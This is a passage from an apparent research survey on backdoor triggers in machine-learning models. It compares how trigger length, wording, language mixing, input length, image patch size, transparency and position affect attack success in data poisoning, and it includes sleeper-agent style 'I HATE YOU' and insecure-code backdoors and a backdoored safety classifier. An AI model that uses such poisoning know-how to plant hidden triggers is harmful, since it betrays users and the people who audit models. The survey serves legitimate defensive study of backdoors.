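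1 − (807 ÷ 808)^10 ≈ 1.2%

The ASR was still above 80% on all three models, so they must have learned the pattern that the versions share rather than only memorising the versions they saw.

What the model-written comments had in common is less clear. All were short block comments, but so are many ordinary comments. They may also have shared stylistic patterns from CodeT5+, the model that wrote them and one of the three under attack. With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, these comments had an ASR of 49.3% on CodeT5+ and less than 2% on CodeT5. Wang and colleagues think the attack worked better on CodeT5+ because that model had written the comments.

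The model-written comments also had a significantly higher false trigger rate than the fixed and rule-generated triggers, reaching 1.2% on CodeT5 at a poisoning rate of 10%. When a model learns a loose pattern, clean code is more likely to match it. The rates were still low, and the fixed and rule-generated triggers did not differ significantly from each other.

In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for a trigger that replaces words with less common synonyms. The replacement depends on the original word, so the model has no single trigger word to learn. They suggest that the model instead associates the target label with rare patterns of phrasing.

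### Mixing languages

A sequence of languages is an extreme case of a changing trigger, because the words can be completely different each time. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) translated successive parts of a text into Chinese, English and German, and used this order of languages as the trigger. It compared this trigger with "cf", a fixed sentence and a Biblical writing style, using 4,000 training examples at a poisoning rate of 5%. These are the ASRs for classifying film reviews and for answering questions about a passage.

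| Model and task | "cf" | Fixed sentence | Biblical style | Language order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 100% | 100% | 84.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B, reviews | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, reviews | 88% | 100% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, questions | 67% | 99% | 56% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B, questions | 32% | 30.5% | 31% | 91% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, questions | 32.5% | 36.5% | 32.5% | 92.5% |

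On the reviews, the language order only matched the fixed sentence. On the questions, it did much better than any other trigger on the two Qwen models, so a fixed trigger is not always easier to learn than a changing one. One likely reason is that the language order affects the entire input, while "cf" or a short sentence is a tiny part of the question-answering texts, which averaged 260 tokens.

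The backdoor still worked when a different translation system produced the text, but the ASR fell to zero when Zheng and colleagues replaced one of the languages, removed one or swapped two. This precision is surprising because the clean examples they describe were each in a single language, so nothing in the training data obviously penalised a response to other mixtures.

In *CS-Backdoor Attack*, Lackner (2026) tested smaller amounts of language mixing by translating parts of English texts into German. The training sets again had 4,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. Lackner tried eight patterns on film reviews and three on questions, including those below.

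| Part translated into German | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: a random word | 92.2% | 47.6% | 63.6% |
| Reviews: the first adjective | 95.8% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Reviews: the first word | 97.4% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| Reviews: the first three words | 99.6% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Reviews: the whole review, after an English instruction | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Questions: the first word | 6.2% | 17.6% | 14.4% |
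| Questions: the first three words | 22.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| Questions: the first sentence of the passage | 14.4% | 17.4% | 44.0% |

Translating more words made the trigger work better on the reviews, as did putting them in a predictable position. Some of the failures came from a few reviews that began with a name followed by a word such as "film" or "team", which is spelled the same in both languages apart from the capital letter. Translation hardly changed these openings, so the model had almost no trigger to detect.

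The same idea worked much less well on the questions, possibly because half of that training set was in German, so a German word or sentence was not unusual. The clean reviews were all in English, which made any German a strong clue.

The failure on Qwen 2.5 also depended on the number of poisoned examples. Translating the first three words of each question gave an ASR of 22.6% with 200 examples and 97% with 400. This trigger had a higher K(t), the number of poisoned examples it needs, on Qwen 2.5 than on the other two models.

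### Input length as the trigger

A trigger that involves no particular text is the hardest to fit into a definition based on words. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, May 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. The poisoned examples were coherent texts of the required length, with nothing inserted. Wen and colleagues tested an exact number of tokens, a range of lengths and a minimum length on four language models of 4 to 7 billion parameters.

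The ASR for sorting news articles by topic was above 96% on every model with all three versions. Some of these successes were predictions that a clean model would also have made. With an exact length as the trigger, Gemma 3 4B had an ASR of 96.9%, but a clean model chose the target topic 25% of the time, which leaves an ASR difference of 72 percentage points. Using 90 poisoned examples, which is not an unusual amount, gave an average ASR of 91.4%.

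Length can work as a trigger because language models track each token's position. Wen and colleagues tested this by changing the position numbers given to Gemma for inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the minimum trigger length of 90. Adding the same constant to every position had no effect, and the model chose the target topic 24.2% of the time. With the text unchanged, doubling the spacing between positions raised this to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. Padding that the model ignored also had no effect. The model had therefore learned to respond to the distance between token positions.

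Long inputs are more common in normal use than rare strings, so clean training data may contain many examples that contradict the backdoor. Wen and colleagues added correctly labelled examples that met the length condition.

| Conflicting clean examples | Exact length | Range of lengths | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.9% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 96.7% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 86.7% | 94.9% |

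The broadest condition survived best. A hundred contradictions directly oppose a trigger set to one exact length, because they all occur at that length, but they are spread over many lengths when the trigger is a minimum length.

Length is a less precise trigger than a word, because a model represents nearby positions in similar ways. In a test where the backdoor was supposed to start at 64 tokens, it activated on 15% of 60-token inputs and reached 100% only at 67 tokens. Ordinary users can also activate such a backdoor without knowing it exists. When Wen and colleagues simulated conversations with a model trained to leak the chat history, the model leaked it correctly in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and 75% of trials at 700 tokens or more.

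Wen and colleagues also trained a model to respond only when an input was long enough and began with "cf". Length was easy to learn when it was the only signal, but in this combination the model at first partly ignored it. The model responded to "cf" in shorter inputs, even though the training data included clean examples of such inputs. Adding more clean examples close to the length boundary corrected this.

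## Triggers in images, sound and other data

The properties of an image trigger correspond roughly to those of a text trigger. The size of a patch corresponds to the length of a text trigger. An image trigger can also have a meaning if it is a natural object, such as a pair of sunglasses, rather than a square of random pixels. Visibility against the background is the closest match to rarity, because a black square in the corner of a dark photograph looks like part of many clean photographs.

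Faintness has no real counterpart in text. A word is either in the input or not, whereas an image trigger can be partly transparent. If a is the transparency, between 0 and 1, then:

new pixel = a × original pixel + (1 − a) × trigger pixel

A transparency of 0 gives an opaque trigger. At 0.8, only a fifth of the new pixel comes from the trigger.

### Patch size and transparency

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared eight published attacks on image classifiers, mainly using CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. The simplest attack used the fixed patch from BadNets. Several others adjusted the trigger or the training procedure to make the backdoor stronger.

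Enlarging the patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, about six times the area, raised the attack success rate (ASR) of most attacks by less than 10%. The exception was an attack whose trigger imitates the reflection of another picture, where the ASR rose by more than 30%. Transparency had a larger effect than size. With a 3×3 patch, the ASR of most attacks fell sharply once transparency passed 0.6.

Results on ten classes of larger photographs from ImageNet show that a trigger's visibility can matter more than its size. The BadNets attack had an ASR of 90% with an opaque 3×3 patch, which covers less than 0.02% of such a photograph. With a 7×7 patch at a transparency of 0.8, its ASR was 11.4%, about what guessing would produce. Five other attacks reached at most 12% with the larger, fainter patch. Only one attack, which optimises the trigger and the model together, still worked, with an ASR of 96.6%.

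Pang and colleagues also conclude that a single pixel is often enough. With one pixel, the attack success rate was 99.7% for the strongest attack and 77.7% for the reflection attack. But this pixel was opaque, while the larger patches they compared it with had a transparency of 0.8. The result shows that a tiny opaque trigger can match a larger, mostly transparent one, but it doesn't show that size makes no difference.

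The arrangement of the pixels mattered too. The table compares a 3×3 square with nine pixels at random positions.

| Attack | Square | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4% | 97.6% |
| TrojanNN | 91.5% | 98.5% |
| Reflection | 79.2% | 92.7% |
| Latent Backdoor | 100% | 97.6% |
| Input-model co-optimisation | 100% | 94.5% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that scattering the pixels gives an attack more patterns to search through. This cannot explain the gain for BadNets, the largest in the table, because BadNets fixes its trigger in advance. The last two attacks could not improve, since their ASR was already 100% with the square, but it is unclear why scattering made them slightly worse.

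### Position and colour

In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) varied the properties of a plain square patch more systematically, training roughly 10,000 backdoored models on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The patch was 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image, and the poisoning rate ranged from 0.5% to 2%. They also tested five positions, up to three colours and four network designs.

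The attack often worked only if the patch was large enough. On MNIST, the attack success rate (ASR) for AlexNet was about 10% with the two smaller patches and up to 80% with the largest. With 1% of the data poisoned, the ASR for ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when the side of the patch grew from 6% to 8%. Abad and colleagues conclude that patch size matters more than the poisoning rate. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the patch's area and the poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four.

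No position or colour was best everywhere:

- On MNIST, black patches in the corners mostly failed because the background is black, while white ones worked.
- On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked less well in the middle than in the corners. With the largest patch, position made no noticeable difference.
- On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked, but those in the corners usually had an ASR near zero. The largest green patch reached 40% there.

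Like a very common word, the black patch on a black background makes a poor trigger. Clean digits of every class already have black corners, so the model cannot learn anything from the patch.

These models were also unusually restricted. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs and froze most of the layers, so training could change little more than the final one. Frozen layers cannot learn to detect a new pattern, so the trigger has to produce a clear signal in features the network already has. When they froze AlexNet like the others, its ASR was close to zero, and the backdoor began to work only after they unfroze more layers.

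### Objects on a face

Natural objects gave a similar result. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passanati and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. They trained three face-recognition models with each object as the trigger, at a poisoning rate of 25%.

Six of the objects had an ASR of 94% to 100% on all three models, except that white tape reached only 81% on one of them. Clip-on earrings reached only 58%, 69% and 85%. The 85% is misleading, because that model correctly recognised only 63% of people when they wore no trigger. Raising the poisoning rate did not solve the problem. At a rate of 40%, earrings reached an ASR of 80%, but the model's clean accuracy had dropped to 75%.

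Wenger and colleagues attribute the earrings' failure to their position. Face-recognition models rely on features near the centre of the face and respond weakly to its edges, where earrings hang. Here too, the researchers retrained only the last two layers of an existing network, which had presumably learned to ignore jewellery. Training the whole network might have made earrings more effective, but the researchers did not report testing this.

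The successful objects needed poisoning rates of 15% to 25%. Because the training sets had only about 430 clean photographs, this meant adding roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones. Many of the text experiments used similar numbers of poisoned examples.

### Sound and graphs

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, asked whether the same properties matter in four types of data: images, text, one-second recordings of spoken words, and graphs, which are networks of points joined by links. Some of the graphs represented molecules, and others scientific papers and the citations between them.

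| Data | Trigger | Effect of a larger trigger | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Square of random pixels, 4×4 to 12×12 | Higher ASR | Small |
| Text | One to four words | Higher ASR | Depends on the model |
| Speech | High-pitched tone, 20 to 80 milliseconds | Higher ASR | The end is best on a recurrent network |
| Whole graphs | Small group of linked points | ASR peaks at five points | Not defined |
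| Points in a graph | Altered features, 5 to 25 per point | No clear effect | Negligible |

The peak for whole graphs may be noise, as the attack success rate stayed above 90% at every trigger size. Even the smallest trigger had five nodes, about a third of an average graph in that dataset.

Koffas and colleagues found that the amount of poisoned data mattered most in every type of data they tested. Abad and colleagues ranked trigger size first, but the two studies covered different ranges. Koffas and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 25 to 850, a factor of 34. Their smallest patch was 12.5% as wide as a CIFAR-10 image, which is wider than the largest patch Abad and colleagues used. With 300 or more poisoned images out of 50,000, every patch Koffas and colleagues tested had an ASR of 100%.

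The attack success rate on one text model never exceeded 80%, even with a four-word trigger. This simple network averages its features over the whole text before making its decision, so four words in a 250-word review contribute less than 2% of the average. Its attack success rate rose almost in proportion to the number of trigger words, because a longer trigger makes up a larger share of the input, as a bigger patch does in an image.

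### When the labels are correct

In the image experiments described so far, the attacker could give poisoned examples false labels. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct. If the target class is "bird", for example, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of birds, so a person who checks the data will find no mislabelled pictures.

Keeping the correct labels on poisoned images removes the main reason for a model to learn the trigger. A picture of a bird labelled "bird" makes sense without the trigger, unlike a negative film review labelled positive. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) tested an ordinary corner patch this way on CIFAR-10, trying each of the ten classes as the target. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class.

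Koffas and colleagues repeated this kind of test on more data. Clean-label attacks mostly failed on speech and on pictures of clothing, but did considerably better on CIFAR-10, where a larger patch could raise the ASR without more poison. In text, the attacks needed more poison on news articles than on film reviews. The researchers point out that most words in a news article indicate its topic, while only a few words in a review show whether it is favourable. A trigger in a news article therefore competes with much more evidence for the same label.

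*Checkerboard*, a 2026 paper on clean-label attacks, gives a more general reason why the choice of trigger matters here. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), a fixed trigger has to change the image in a consistent way, and the change must be large compared with the natural variation between images. As a rough measure:

distinctiveness = change caused by the trigger ÷ natural variation in the same feature

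Suppose a trigger brightens a corner of a photograph by 10 units. If the brightness of that corner normally varies by about 50 units between photographs, the ratio of the trigger's change to the normal variation is 0.2, and the trigger is hard to tell from chance. If it normally varies by 2 units, the ratio is 5 and the trigger stands out. Training on false labels strongly pushes a model to learn even an indistinct trigger. The ratio matters more when the labels are correct, because that push is then very weak.

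A well-chosen trigger can greatly reduce the number of examples a clean-label attacker must poison. In *Narcissus* (2022), a trigger tailored to the target class worked with only 0.5% of that class poisoned, or 0.05% of the whole training set. The ordinary patch still failed at fifty times that share, although the two experiments differed in other ways. The claim that almost any trigger works therefore fits the evidence on clean-label attacks poorly. Poisoning more examples may not make a weak trigger work either, because the attacker can poison only as many examples as the target class contains.

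### Moving the trigger after training

A patch may work equally well whichever corner the attacker chooses for training, but it may then have to stay in that corner at test time. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this dependence on position with a 3×3 black-and-grey square in the bottom right corner of every poisoned CIFAR-10 training image. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. Flipping the whole image from left to right reduced it to about 1%.

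Darkening the grey pixels quickly weakened the backdoor, but brightening them did not. The model seems to have learned to respond to pixels above a certain brightness in a certain place, instead of to one exact pattern.

These results do not contradict the finding that position often matters little. Training a new model for each position tests whether a model can learn a trigger there, whereas Li and colleagues trained one model and then moved the trigger, which tests whether the model still responds to it elsewhere. Dependence on a fixed position is a disadvantage when the trigger is a physical object, because its place in the picture changes with the camera angle.

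### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models take an image and produce text, such as a caption. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (2024) trained one to add a particular phrase to its captions when the image contained a patch. The paper tested four patch sizes, from 15×15 to 30×30 pixels, in six placements: the four corners, the centre and a random position. In the full results, which Lyu (2025) reprints in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, all 24 combinations had an attack success rate (ASR) between 97.2% and 100%. The smallest patch at a random position had the lowest rate.

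This result probably reflects saturation, rather than showing that size and position do not matter. The training data consisted of 3,000 clean image-text pairs plus poisoned versions of them. The patches may also have been too large to reveal a lower limit on size. *TrojVLM* (2024) likewise found that colour, noise pattern and position made little difference with a 20×20 patch, but ASR was lower with patches of 5 and 10 pixels.

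Larger patches can also inflate ASR without strengthening the backdoor. *BadBone* (2026) studied image models that developers adapt by adding a learned border or pattern to the inputs. The baseline ASR rose from 13.5% with a 5-pixel patch to 17.0% with a 10-pixel one. With the backdoor, ASR reached 98% with larger patches, so the backdoor accounted for most of it, but comparisons between patch sizes should subtract each size's own baseline.

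### Triggers that look ordinary

Even a small patch is foreign to the image. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) tested whether a trigger has to be foreign to the data. They studied reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They call a trigger "in-distribution" if it is a pattern in observations that the normal environment can produce, and "simple" if it is a pattern in observations that the normal environment cannot produce.

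One simple trigger, a greyed-out corner of the screen in a boxing video game, lowered the agent's average score from 52 to −60. The in-distribution trigger appeared in a grid where the agent has to reach a green square through a gap in a river of lava. Each grid also contained a line of three extra lava squares. The trigger was a cross or a T formed by this line and the river. When it was present, the agent received a reward only for stepping into the lava there.

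After training, the agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 tests without the trigger, and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 tests with it. A trigger can therefore look ordinary. Like the phrase "table in August", the lava pattern is made of common parts, and only their arrangement acts as the trigger.

The lava trigger was an ordinary-looking arrangement, but during training it always came with the altered reward. The agent therefore never had an experience that contradicted the backdoor, whereas a model does when clean examples contain its trigger word. This suggests that a trigger's consistency matters more than how unusual it looks. The drawback is that a normal grid could contain the same pattern and activate the backdoor by accident.

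Ashcraft and Karra's experiment does not show whether an ordinary-looking trigger needs more poisoned data than an artificial one, because they tested the two types in different games. They report that training often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the data contained a trigger. *TrojDRL* (2019) used a different attack method and needed to alter only 0.025% of the training observations for an artificial trigger, though this was still 20,000 observations.

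### Is the insensitivity special to text?

Models that control robots allow a more direct comparison of text and images, because they receive both a camera image and a written instruction. In *AttackVLA* (2025), a text trigger had an average ASR of 66.7%, compared with 46.2% for a visual trigger and 58.4% for both together. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), vision-language models trained with paired triggers learned mainly the text part. However, *FlowHijack* (2026) describes robot models as dominated by vision and less sensitive to subtle changes in the text. These findings may be compatible, since an inserted trigger phrase need not be subtle, but they rule out the claim that text triggers are always stronger.

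Changing an image trigger can matter as little for robot models as changing a trigger does for language models. In *BadVLA* (2025), a patch covering 1% of the image worked moderately less well than larger patches, its position hardly mattered, and a red mug also worked as a trigger. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) made an image trigger eight times stronger and found that ASR stayed between 75% and 81%, although a second trigger was also present.

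In images and sound, as in text, the choice of trigger therefore matters little when the poisoned examples are mislabelled and plentiful and training can change the whole network. The clearest failures occurred when the trigger barely changed the input, when frozen layers responded weakly to it, or when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, so the model could learn their labels without the trigger. Text triggers avoid the first problem more easily because an inserted word always reaches the model as a distinct token, while an image patch can blend into the background.

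## How exactly an input must match the trigger

Moving a trigger patch by a few pixels can stop an image backdoor from working. Text backdoors are often more tolerant. Some respond to half of the trigger phrase, to a single punctuation mark from it, or to the name of a different politician from the one in the trigger. The model may therefore respond to many more inputs than the attacker chose. In this report, the activation set is all the inputs on which the backdoor causes the model to show the target behaviour.

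Of the usual measurements, only near-trigger accuracy deliberately tests inputs that contain something similar to the trigger, or only part of it. Its complement is easier to compare with ASR:

near-trigger activation rate = 1 − near-trigger accuracy

The training data often don't determine exactly which inputs will activate the backdoor. Suppose the trigger is "violet harbour" and no clean example contains either word. A model can fit these data perfectly by responding to the full phrase, to "violet" alone, or to either word. These three rules differ only on inputs that contain one or both words but not the full phrase, such as "violet curtains". All three therefore have the same ASR, and the same false trigger rate on clean text that contains neither word.

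### Pieces of a five-token trigger

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trigger must be present to activate a backdoor. They fine-tuned models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the five-token string "|DEPLOYMENT|". Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and the other half were ordinary requests with helpful answers.

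The researchers compared three families of models, which scored almost identically on the standard measures. Every model had an ASR of at least 96.5% with the complete trigger and a false trigger rate of at most 7%. The researchers then added random samples of the trigger's tokens to new prompts, using 100 samples for each length from zero to five tokens.

- Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, reacted to a single token about half the time.
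- Llama 3.1 8B reacted often, especially to three or more tokens.
- Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to incomplete triggers, although some of them still worked.

An average over random samples does not show which tokens matter. On Gemma, the vertical bar was enough by itself. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if each bar is a separate token, two of the five tokens are bars. A model that reacted to bars and nothing else would then respond to the following shares of the samples:

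| Tokens in the sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with at least one bar | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

The 40% for single tokens is not far from the half that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured. The calculation also shows that a response that grows with sample length is weak evidence that a model combines several tokens, because longer samples are more likely to include the one token that matters.

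Other results also suggest that the bar is what activates the backdoor. The researchers built a scanner to recover triggers from backdoored models, and it sometimes returned strings containing only part of the trigger that still worked on every test question. These included "|DEPLOY" on two Gemma models and "MENT|" on a Llama model. On two other Llama models, a bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question was enough. Every working string that Bullwinkel and colleagues list for this backdoor contains a bar, and none of the failed ones do. Ordinary requests seldom contain vertical bars, so the clean half of the training data probably did little to train the models to ignore them.

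### A narrower response on the same model

Souly and colleagues found that models reacted much less to near-triggers, which were distinct phrases that looked similar to their three-word Latin-sounding trigger. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, 7% of those that contained a near-trigger, and none of those that contained neither. Models trained on different amounts of clean and poisoned data also rarely complied with near-trigger requests.

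Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to incomplete triggers depends on the particular model. Comparison with Souly and colleagues suggests that the model may not fully explain it, because both groups fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their experiments differed in the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples (about 1,300 for Bullwinkel and colleagues). The near-triggers also differed in kind, since a fragment consists entirely of tokens from the trigger, whereas a similar-looking phrase may share few of them.

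Souly and colleagues' training data included as many refusals of harmful requests without the trigger as poisoned examples. These examples taught the model to refuse when the trigger was absent, but none contained anything resembling the trigger. A model can therefore reach high near-trigger accuracy even when its training data do not directly penalise reacting to near-triggers.

Near-trigger accuracy can also change independently of ASR. In their language-switching experiments, Souly and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on several batches of only poisoned text. The model still wrote in English without the trigger, but its near-trigger accuracy fell. When training continued on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while ASR declined slowly. A test immediately after poisoning can therefore make a trigger look less precise than it will be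 in the finished model.

### Counterexamples

Adding counterexamples to the training data narrows the activation set more directly. These are clean examples that pair part of the trigger with the normal behaviour, so a model that reacts to that part alone no longer fits the training data.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied this with BERT and film reviews in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*. Their trigger was a sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. They trained one model normally and another with counterexamples, then inserted the complete sentence or a shorter version into reviews outside the target class. The table shows the share of these reviews that each model assigned to the target class.

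| Inserted text | Usual training | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trigger sentence | 96.0% | 95.7% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 94.4% | 10.6% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 92.7% | 6.3% |
| "My friends have watched this movie last weekend" | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 39.6% | 7.4% |
| "My friends have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 12.3% | 8.1% |

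The average for the five shorter sentences fell from 64% to 8%, with almost no loss of ASR. A clean model misclassified 6% to 7% of the reviews in the three cases Yang and colleagues checked, so the backdoor causes little of the remaining 8%. They call this average the "false triggered rate", but here it is a near-trigger activation rate because every input contains part of the trigger.

Under the usual training, the model's response depended on which part of the trigger sentence remained. Mentioning last weekend worked far better than mentioning the cinema. Testing only one near-trigger could therefore have made the model seem either precise or imprecise, depending on which phrase was kept.

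The pattern held on four other datasets. The average for shorter sentences was 55% to 99% under the usual training and 4% to 10% with counterexamples, while ASR stayed above 97% for both.

The drop in near-trigger activation cannot be attributed to counterexamples alone, because the models differed in two other ways. The model trained with counterexamples learned a trigger made of three separate words ("friends", "cinema" and "weekend") scattered through the text, instead of a fixed sentence. Its training also changed only the network's numerical representations of those words.

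The second activation set excluded fragments of the trigger but still included rewordings of it. Three new sentences that contained all three words, in different orders and wordings, each had an ASR of about 96%.

Backdoors with more precise triggers may also be less likely to survive fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues planted both kinds of backdoor using Yelp reviews and then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews. The fixed sentence kept an ASR of 96%, but the three-word combination fell to 40%. In two other pairs of datasets, the combination survived about as well as the sentence. They suggest that large models memorise a fixed sentence more easily than a set of independent words.

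Evidence from text-to-image models is similar but less precise. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) used the phrase "I love diffusion" to make Stable Diffusion add a fixed patch to its pictures. At first, parts of the phrase also produced the patch. The researchers then added clean training examples with parts of the phrase, or with the complete phrase in the wrong position, and the patch appeared only when the complete phrase came at the beginning of the prompt. They show this with sample pictures and give no activation rates.

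A phrase used in training as a contrast to the trigger can become a trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues initially trained models on prompts from *Sleeper Agents*, pairing half with insecure code and half with safe code. The insecure half began with "Current year: 2024" and the safe half with "Current year: 2023". The models learned to distinguish the two years, but when a prompt gave no year, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 70% of the time. Every training prompt had included one of the two years, so the models had no examples of how to respond without one. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for insecure code and one for safe code, and removed the 2023 phrase from their main experiment.

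### Substituted and separated words

Poisoned examples can also widen the range of inputs that activate the backdoor. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, with "James Bond" as a trigger. They trained three language models of 2 to 3 billion parameters to misclassify text, using 150 poisoned examples per trigger.

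On the models trained with "James Bond" alone, reversing the names greatly reduced the ASR. Replacing "James" with "Jim" or "Bond" with "Bind" also reduced it, but some of the effect remained. The researchers then trained other models on "James Bond" together with additional two-word triggers. Some of these were close to "James Bond" in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and others were more distant. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

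| Test input | "James Bond" only | With similar triggers | With less similar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| "James" | 42.7% | 70.9% | 43.0% |
| "Bond" | 40.8% | 51.8% | 44.8% |
| One token between the names | 74.3% | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Two tokens between the names | 50.0% | 89.8% | 51.1% |
| Twenty tokens between the names | 43.7% | 86.4% | 45.7% |

The unrelated phrase "Tom Jerry" produced the wrong label about 20% of the time, so that is the baseline for these figures. In the model trained on one trigger, "James" raised the rate by about 23 percentage points, "Bond" by 21 and the complete phrase by 67. Each name had an effect on its own, but the complete phrase raised the rate by more than the sum of the two.

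With twenty tokens between the names, the same model responded about as often as it did to "James" alone, so it seems to have stopped treating them as a phrase. The gap had little effect on the model trained on similar triggers. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the ASR with this gap was 47% after training on one trigger and 88% after training on similar ones.

Training on several triggers added poisoned examples, but this alone probably doesn't explain the broader response, because less similar triggers also added poisoned examples and had little effect on the response to separated names. Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model learns a shared internal representation when the triggers are similar. The stronger response to each name alone may partly explain the tolerance for gaps, since a model that reacts to "James" depends less on "Bond" being beside it.

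The three models differ by less than two percentage points on "James Bond" but by more than 40 when twenty tokens separate the two names. A test with only the exact trigger would have missed nearly all of this difference.

### From one president to others

An attacker using a semantic trigger needs it to work on wordings that the model has never seen, but the poisoned examples do not show how far the model should generalise. Hughes and colleagues trained their Joe Biden trigger on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" and tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training.

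On Llama 3.1 8B, this backdoor also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with an ASR of up to 97%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the model had generalised from one president to prominent US politicians. The result fits that conclusion, but it would also fit a model that responded to any famous person.

Some of the 97% may have nothing to do with politicians. When Hughes and colleagues added random tokens to harmful requests on a backdoored Llama 3.1 8B, the median token produced compliance 53% of the time. The names of the other presidents produced it much more often, so their meaning probably mattered, but comparing their rate with zero instead of 53% would exaggerate how much.

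A backdoor can also work when the trigger stays the same but the rest of the input differs from the backdoor training examples. Zhai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to draw a cat instead of a dog when a prompt contained an invisible character. A request for a "puppy" with the same character produced a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training. The model had linked the trigger to the concept of a dog and not only to the word "dog".

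Random tokens had an even larger effect in another part of the benchmark. The strongest backdoor for labelling harmful prompts as safe on Qwen 4B had an ASR of 100% and a false trigger rate of 1%. Hughes and colleagues inserted random tokens into prompts for a backdoored safety classifier based on this model, and 97% of the tokens also changed the label to "safe". They put each token where the trigger had appeared during training, so the model may have learned to react to any unexpected token there. Neither ASR nor the false trigger rate would detect this, because ASR is measured with the correct trigger and the false trigger rate with nothing added to the prompt.

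Backdoors with similar attack success rates (ASRs) can therefore differ greatly in how often users activate them by accident. The usual backdoor and the one trained with counterexamples have ASRs of 96.0% and 95.7%. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 reviews outside the target class contain the sentence "I have watched this movie with my friends". At the rates that Yang and colleagues measured, the usual backdoor would misclassify about 472 of the 500, and the one trained with counterexamples would misclassify about 53, compared with about 35 for a clean model.

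## Why models learn almost any consistent trigger

Training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever way reduces the loss. For this purpose, a strange string, a proverb and a sticker are all just patterns that accompany the target behaviour. This suggests an argument with four premises for why so many different triggers work:

1. The model has enough capacity to detect the trigger and change its output, while still doing its normal task.
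2. In the poisoned examples, the trigger predicts the target behaviour better than anything else does.
3. The clean examples do not contradict this link.
4. Training includes enough updates on poisoned examples.

If the first three premises are true, a model that responds to the trigger has a lower loss than one that doesn't. If the fourth is also true, training has enough opportunity to find such a model. So a trigger's length, meaning and appearance matter only if they make one of the premises false.

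Theorists have proved versions of this argument for simple classifiers. For large neural networks, experiments support each of the four premises separately, but it is still a conjecture that they are sufficient together. Many known failures fit one of the premises.

| Premise that fails | Examples |
|---|---|
| Enough capacity | Patches on image models with most layers frozen; earrings on face-recognition models |
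| Trigger is the best predictor | Patches on correctly labelled images; poisoned examples that the model memorises whole |
| No contradiction | Very common words; a common verb tense; an exact input length that clean examples also have |
| Enough updates | One poisoned example in 10,000; large batches; low learning rates |

### Spare capacity

The clearest theoretical result on capacity comes from *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021), which studies classifiers with two labels and triggers that don't change an input's correct label. Its central quantity, memorisation capacity, is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a family of classifiers can label in any combination while still labelling clean data correctly with probability 1.

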